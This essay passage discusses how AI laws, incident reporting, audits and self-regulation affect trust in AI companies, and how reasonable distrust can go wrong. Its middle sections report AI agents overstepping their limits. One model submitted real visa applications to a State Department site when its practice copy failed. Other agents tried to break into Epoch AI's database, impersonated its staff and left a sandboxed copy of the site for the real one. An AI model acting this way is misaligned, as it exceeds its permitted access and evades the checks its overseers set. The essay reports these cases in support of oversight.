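A reform can make an AI company's claims more credible by lowering the company's miss rate, making its record easier to check, or giving it more to lose by lying. Three American states have passed laws that try to do some of this for developers of frontier AI, the most capable models. The details in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

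| Law | When it applies | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

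Publishing a safety framework mainly makes a company's promises easier to check. Outsiders can compare the framework with what the company does, and can compare it with earlier versions to see whether the company has weakened it. A framework lowers the miss rate only if the company follows it and its safety measures work. A vague framework is hard to violate, so a company that wants to avoid embarrassment has a reason to promise little.

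Incident reports should make companies' records more complete, but only for incidents the law covers. The Hugging Face hack was probably the year's best-known AI incident, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that California officials said it didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules don't require an independent investigation. According to GovAI, the public has learned about recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents broke into.

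Reporting lowers the miss rate only if someone finds the cause and other companies act on it. Reporting that a model escaped from a test, without explaining how, adds to the company's record but doesn't help anyone prevent the next escape.

The penalty for lying will remain fairly low. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any of them. If hiding an incident saved a company $50 million in sales, the fine alone wouldn't deter it, even if it were certain to get caught. Losing its driverless permits probably hurt Cruise much more than its $500,000 fine did. California's protection for whistleblowers may deter lying more than a small fine would, because it makes a lie more likely to come out.

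Federal rules are less settled. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise filling in a government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

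The White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies also published advice on preparing for and responding to incidents, but following it is voluntary.

Disclosures like Anthropic's can make an honest company look worse than a secretive one. Suppose two companies each have 50 incidents a year, but one reports 40 and the other reports five. Anyone who only counts the reports will wrongly trust the second company more. If every company has to report the same kinds of incident, the counts become easier to compare, though a company that doesn't look for incidents will still have few to report.

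*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, finds that recent incidents have damaged trust in AI. The gaps it identifies include independent verification of safety claims and mandatory incident reporting.

### What can an audit add?

Independent audits, which Illinois was the first state to require, could help repair a company's credibility. An auditor may find dangers that the company missed, and can tell outsiders whether the company's account of its testing is true. A company that wants to lie about its tests would have to deceive the auditor too.

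How much an auditor lowers the miss rate depends on whether it looks where the company did not. In the earlier worked example, the company missed 60 percent of dangers, and a 6.9 percent chance of danger remained after it gave a reassurance. If an auditor catches half of the dangers the company missed and raises no false alarms, the combined miss rate falls to 30 percent, and the chance of danger after both give a reassurance is 3.6 percent. An auditor that merely repeats the company's tests will probably miss the same dangers, and the chance will stay close to 6.9 percent.

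As with the European bank stress tests, thousands of pages from an AI auditor wouldn't help much if they left out the danger that worried people most, or if nobody had to act on a bad result.

Illinois' audits also start too late for some current warnings. Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents covers the period up to September 2027, and the first audits aren't due until 2028.

### Could the industry police itself?

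OpenAI said on September 15, 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies reportedly hope to launch it by early 2027 (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

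The model for this body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The SEC supervises FINRA, but the AI body would have no government oversight. Stan reports that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) describes a different proposal, which Amodei made in June. He called for mandatory outside audits and for governments to have the power to block dangerous AI models, much as they stop unsafe planes from flying. Under that plan, a company that failed a test could not simply overrule the result or leave the organisation that ran it.

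A self-regulating body could still lower the miss rate by enforcing a common standard for tests that companies have too little reason to pay for alone. Common reporting rules would also make the companies' records easier to compare. But nobody has said what the body could do to a company that lied to it or ignored its standards. If the worst penalty is expulsion and a company can do without membership, the body will do little to deter lying.

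The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, argues that design choices will decide whether a FINRA-style regulator works. Two obvious choices are who appoints its leaders and whether it must publish bad results. If the three founding companies choose the leaders and can keep the results private, outsiders will have to rely on little more than the companies' word.

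### Who checks the auditors?

After an audit, the public has to decide whether to trust the auditor rather than the company. People who can't test an AI system usually can't judge whether someone else has tested it properly. The patient in Hardwig's example who asks a second doctor about the first has the same problem.

Many of the auditors needed don't exist yet. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation because it contains much more about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk or who would measure it. Most of what the proposed system needs to work still has to be built, much of it by policymakers.

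Existing evaluators make mistakes too. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in October by Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation firm. The firm gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory sent them to a copy of the site, but they realised this and returned to the real one twice. The firm later admitted to a gap in its oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

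Trajectory and Epoch each published an account of what happened, although no law required it. Neely, a consultant, thinks that each was honest partly because it knew the other would publish. This is only one case, and Neely concedes that both organisations had reputations to protect. But it suggests that audit rules should require the auditor and the company to each publish an account that the other cannot edit. Readers could then look for contradictions without understanding the technology.

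Audits are also weaker if AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, as borrowers do with credit rating agencies. Neely gives two older examples of inspectors that insurers funded instead: Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships, and Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices. An insurer loses money when a ship that passed inspection sinks, so it has a reason to want strict inspections. Insurers of AI companies would have a similar reason to want strict audits, but only for losses they could cover. They could not cover the end of civilisation, so this incentive would be weakest for the danger that Altman, Brockman and Coxon warned about.

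Auditors can also build a track record. Mandatory incident reports would help by showing what happened to the systems each auditor had passed, much as defaults show how accurate credit ratings were. This would take years, since serious incidents are rare and the Illinois audits haven't begun.

A regulator could get some evidence sooner by planting faults in systems and having auditors look for them. Suppose an auditor examines 20 models without knowing which ten have a planted fault. If it finds seven of the faults and wrongly reports one in a sound model, its miss rate in the test is 30 percent and its false-alarm rate is 10 percent. Nobody has those two rates for an AI company. Twenty models is a small sample, though, and the regulator could plant only the kinds of fault that somebody already knows how to make, so an auditor could do well on the test and still miss a new kind.

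## When does reasonable distrust become a mistake?

An auditor can be right about an AI system and still fail to persuade people who no longer believe anyone who works with the industry. Some of those people have good reasons for their distrust, and others have taken it too far. Philosophers have written about how to tell the difference, mostly in science and medicine.

### When is distrust reasonable?

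In *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, Irzik and Kurtulmus give four conditions for warranted trust. The scientist must honestly report what they believe, and the claim must come from reliable research. The listener must treat the scientist's word as a strong but not conclusive reason to believe the claim, and must have good reasons to think the scientist is honest and the research is reliable.

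A scientist can deserve trust even when the listener lacks good reasons to think so. Irzik and Kurtulmus give the example of the Tuskegee experiments, in which American doctors misled the Black men whose syphilis they were studying. African Americans who know this history may reasonably ask a doctor for more evidence than other patients would. The doctor may be honest, so distrust can be reasonable and still be wrong about that doctor.

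People can also have reason to withhold trust from an honest and competent source that worries about different mistakes than they do. Irzik and Kurtulmus imagine a teacher whose two assistants each report a student for cheating. One assistant worries about accusing innocent students, and the other about letting cheaters escape. A teacher who shares the first worry should act more readily on the first assistant's report. Similarly, someone who would accept many false alarms to avoid one disaster has reason to discount reassurances from an AI regulator that worries mainly about delaying useful products.

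Goldenberg (2022), in *Public trust in science*, applies similar reasoning to vaccines. People who hesitate to vaccinate often cite Vioxx, the opioid crisis and scandals over faulty medical devices. Goldenberg argues that these failures damaged trust and that the relationships between companies, researchers and regulators that allowed them have changed little. Telling people that science is trustworthy overall doesn't help much, because they still have to work out whether a particular case is an exception. Goldenberg adds that parents who research vaccines themselves often become more hesitant.

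The Vioxx case is a reason to be wary of a new vaccine if nearly all the evidence comes from its manufacturer. Like the Dengvaxia case, it is a much weaker reason to refuse a vaccine with a long record.

### Four ways distrust goes wrong

D'Cruz points out in *Trust and Distrust* that not trusting someone is different from distrusting them. A person with no evidence either way can wait and see. People who have lost trust in a source could often do the same, but some go on to distrust it without enough evidence.

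Reasonable distrust can become a mistake when people believe the opposite of what a source says. For example, someone who distrusts drug regulators may hear one warn that a supposed cancer cure is dangerous and conclude that it must be safe. That makes sense only if the regulator is more likely to warn about safe drugs than about dangerous ones. Even then, the warning may be only weak evidence of safety. If a source warned about 40 percent of dangerous products and 50 percent of harmless ones, its warning should lower belief in danger from 10 percent to about 8 percent. Dishonest sources are rarely even that informative. If a company calls all its products safe, its reassurance isn't evidence of either safety or danger.

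People may also mistakenly distrust a whole category of sources. *Reasons to Renounce Distrust* (D'Cruz, 2017) describes a flight from Detroit on which a passenger fell unconscious. A Black doctor named Cross offered to help, but a flight attendant didn't believe her and said they were looking for "actual physicians", which delayed the man's care. Cross had done nothing to earn distrust, so this was prejudice rather than an overreaction to a failure. But someone who dismisses a university researcher because OpenAI released a flawed chatbot makes a similar mistake, by judging the researcher by a category such as "AI expert" instead of by anything the researcher has done.

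Distrust of one source can lead people to trust a worse one. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a study of 12 patients suggesting that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might lead to autism. Irzik and Kurtulmus don't blame people who believed Wakefield at first, because he worked at a major teaching hospital and the study appeared in The Lancet, a leading medical journal.

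Parents' distrust was harder to excuse by 2002, when the alleged link between the MMR vaccine and autism dominated the British news. The Medical Research Council, a government agency, had published a report for the public in 2001 that found no good evidence for the link. The report listed its reviewers' credentials and possible conflicts of interest, and explained how much weight different kinds of evidence deserved. Irzik and Kurtulmus conclude that parents could have worked out whom to trust "with some effort".

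That may underestimate the effort. About half of the press stories gave Wakefield's claims and the scientific consensus equal coverage, and 32 percent contained only information against the vaccine. The public also didn't yet know that he had been paid to look for evidence for a lawsuit against vaccine manufacturers, or was involved in a patent application for a rival measles vaccine. But parents who doubted the government because of its interests should have asked about Wakefield's too. In 2010 the General Medical Council found him guilty of serious professional misconduct, and The Lancet retracted the study.

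The fourth mistake is to reject evidence that people can check without trusting whoever supplied it. Suppose an AI company says its model has found a flaw in a web browser and gives the browser's developers the steps to reproduce it. If the developers follow the steps and the browser crashes, the flaw is real, whatever the company hoped to gain by reporting it. Most users can't run the test, but they can find out whether the developers confirmed the flaw.

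Checkable evidence can still mislead if the source chooses what to show. Cruise's crash video was real but, according to California's regulators, left out the car dragging a pedestrian. Someone who distrusts a company can accept what its evidence proves and still ask what it left out.

### Can distrust prove itself right?

Distrust is hard to correct partly because it affects how people interpret new evidence. D'Cruz cites the philosopher Trudy Govier, who observed that when we distrust someone, we tend to suspect that even their good behaviour is a trick. If a company publishes its test results, a suspicious reader may dismiss them as public relations, and if it doesn't, the same reader may take the silence as proof of a cover-up. Neither is really evidence for the reader's distrust if both would have confirmed it.

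Distrust can also change the behaviour of the person it targets. D'Cruz argues that people who are wrongly distrusted have fewer chances to prove themselves and less reason to act well, since nothing they do seems to help. This argument is about individuals, but something similar could happen to a government agency for practical reasons. If companies and the public stop reporting problems to it because they think it is useless, it will miss more dangers and become less useful.

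Acting on distrust can hide the evidence that would correct it. Someone who ignores a true warning may learn that it was true when the harm occurs, but someone who avoids a safe product because they distrust a true reassurance never learns that it was safe. Excessive distrust of reassurances can therefore last longer than excessive distrust of warnings.

D'Cruz's remedy is to entrust the other person with something valuable, even while suspicious, to give them a chance to show they deserve trust. He calls the attitude behind this "humble trust". It involves doubting one's own feelings of trust and distrust, and being curious about who might respond well to being trusted.

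This advice suits a flight attendant, but it is less convincing when the other party is a powerful institution. Passengers who trust a regulator with their safety as an experiment risk injury, and the people with the most reason for distrust often have the fewest resources to fall back on. D'Cruz recognises this problem, asking what right anyone has to be brave on behalf of people in a more precarious position. Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, also argue that warranted distrust can protect both the person who feels it and others.

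Goldenberg puts the burden of repairing trust on institutions, because they created many of the reasons for distrust and can remove them, for example by reducing conflicts of interest in research. That seems fair, but an institution's next claim may be true even if the institution is to blame for people's distrust. If a health department's past failures lead a parent to refuse the measles vaccine, the department may deserve the blame, but the child can still catch measles.

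### Can openness reduce trust that people ought to have?

Institutions that want to win back trust usually promise to be more open. The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have no basic duty to be open, transparent, sincere or honest with the public, and that demanding these things can be dangerous.

Moore (2018) argues in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that a layperson who believes a scientific claim assumes that claims meeting scientific standards deserve belief, and that scientific institutions work well enough for published claims to meet those standards. Climate sceptics mostly doubt that the institutions work. But many people judge whether institutions work by a mistaken idea of how good science is done, so accurate information about what scientists do can persuade them that a sound institution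 is failing.

John's main example is "Climategate". In 2009, shortly before an international climate summit, climate scientists' emails became public. In one, a scientist wrote of using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". In another, a scientist refused to share data because "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it". Moore says that on closer inspection the emails contained nothing like corruption or fraud, but they looked bad to outsiders. The refusal also shows how suspicion of critics can lead to secrecy, which gives the critics another reason for suspicion.

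*Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, so scientists should hide bad news if trust is all that matters. The paper instead recommends correcting the public's idealised picture of science. AI companies have a similar difficulty when they report faults, because some readers may not realise that good testing is supposed to find them.

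John goes further. He thinks experts may sometimes "well-lead" people, which means getting them to believe something true by glossing over complications or claiming more precision than the evidence supports. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, describes John's example of a shepherd who sees one wolf near the sheep and shouts that there is a pack. The villagers come running because of a falsehood, but they are right that the sheep are in danger. John still thinks scientists shouldn't engage in "wishful speaking", which Figdor explains as presenting poorly established claims to serve some goal other than knowledge.

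Figdor replies that the shepherd's lie, like wishful speaking, is wrong because it treats people's beliefs as tools. The lie is also risky in practice, because people choose precautions to match the danger they expect. Villagers who expect a pack may leave their own homes unguarded to fight one wolf.

Moore's objection matters most for a source with a bad record, because well-leading works only if the audience already trusts the speaker and doesn't find out about it. A discredited regulator lacks that trust, and people are watching it closely.

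Exaggerating warnings could backfire if people find out. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator will issue ten warnings about real risks. If it describes each risk accurately, 60 percent of people will respond to each warning. If it exaggerates, 80 percent will respond until someone exposes the exaggeration, and only 20 percent will respond afterwards. Exaggeration then produces more responses in total only if it goes unexposed for at least seven warnings.

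Moore and Figdor also think John pays too little attention to the other people involved. Moore points out that most people rely on politicians, journalists and campaign groups to investigate and interpret leaked emails for them. During the AIDS epidemic, many people trusted the activist group ACT UP to scrutinise medical research. Its members learned enough to challenge how scientists ran clinical trials, and such criticism can improve both the research and public trust in it. Figdor adds that people who don't trust scientists can easily turn to someone else, so scientists have to earn their attention, and openness is one way to do it.

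John is probably right that publishing raw internal records can mislead people, but this is a reason to explain them and let knowledgeable outsiders examine them, not to hide them. Secrecy is an especially poor choice for AI companies, since several already have to persuade people that they aren't hiding something.

### What should a distrusted regulator say when it is right?

Suppose a government agency once approved an AI system that harmed people, and it now has good evidence that a different system can help criminals break into hospital networks. Many people think the agency is only 1.5 times as likely to warn about a dangerous system as about a harmless one. If they initially put the chance of danger at 10 percent, the agency's warning should raise that to only 14 percent.

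The agency should first explain why its earlier failure doesn't affect this warning, if that is true. For example, it may have relied on the company's own reports when it approved the first system, but tested the second one itself. An apology alone wouldn't tell people this. If the agency has rarely issued warnings, it can mention that too. Anyone can check the number, and a source that is reluctant to warn may deserve more belief when it does.

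The agency can also recommend precautions that make sense even to someone who barely believes its warning. Under the cost-loss rule, a hospital that sees a 14 percent chance of an attack that would cost it $10 million should spend up to $1.4 million on a fully effective precaution. Keeping a spare copy of patient records offline would probably cost much less than that. Closing the network for a month might cost more, so the agency needs better evidence before asking for it.

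Honestly stating uncertainty may not make a warning more persuasive. Students deciding whether to salt roads trusted a computer program's advice more when it came with a probability, but the program was unfamiliar and they had no reason to resent it. Figdor notes that scientific uncertainty leaves many people confused about what to do, and that companies have sometimes encouraged doubt to delay regulation. Schipani writes in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science* that the public tends to see scientists as sources of indisputable facts who are trustworthy only when they agree. An agency that admits doubt may therefore look incompetent.

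The main benefit of stating uncertainty comes later. If the agency issues many warnings that each give a 30 percent chance of an attack, people can check whether an attack follows about three in ten of them. That would help rebuild its record, though it does little for the hospitals at risk now.

Checkable evidence can help immediately, because hospitals can test their own networks without trusting the agency. But instructions for reproducing an attack would also help criminals, so the agency could give the details privately to hospitals' security staff, who could try the attack on a copy of their systems. The public would then have to rely on the hospitals, but a hospital's decision to pay for repairs after running its own test is better evidence than another statement from the agency.

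An independent body could persuade people who can't run tests themselves. Suppose it has the same error rates as the trusted source in the earlier examples, 10 percent for false alarms and 10 percent for missed dangers. If it examines the system separately and also warns of danger, their belief that the system is dangerous should rise from 14 to 60 percent.

The Medical Research Council's report on MMR suggests that good evidence and disclosed interests may not be enough to persuade doubters. The report appeared before the media storm of 2002 and didn't prevent it. The council was also a government agency, so it wasn't an obvious choice for persuading people who distrusted the government. If Levy is right that people mostly extend trust they already have, the body should be one the doubters already respect, as many people affected by AIDS respected ACT UP. For hospital networks, that might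 be a patients' group with its own technical advisers.

The agency should also answer critics' questions in public. *Expanding epistemic public trust* (Avitabile and Demichelis, 2024) proposes that experts deserve trust only if they help rather than obstruct public discussion. An agency that answers a reasonable objection with "trust the experts" gives people another reason for doubt, especially if the experts were wrong last time.

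Finally, the agency must let the independent body publish its findings even if the body concludes there is no danger. Otherwise, the body's agreement will count for little.
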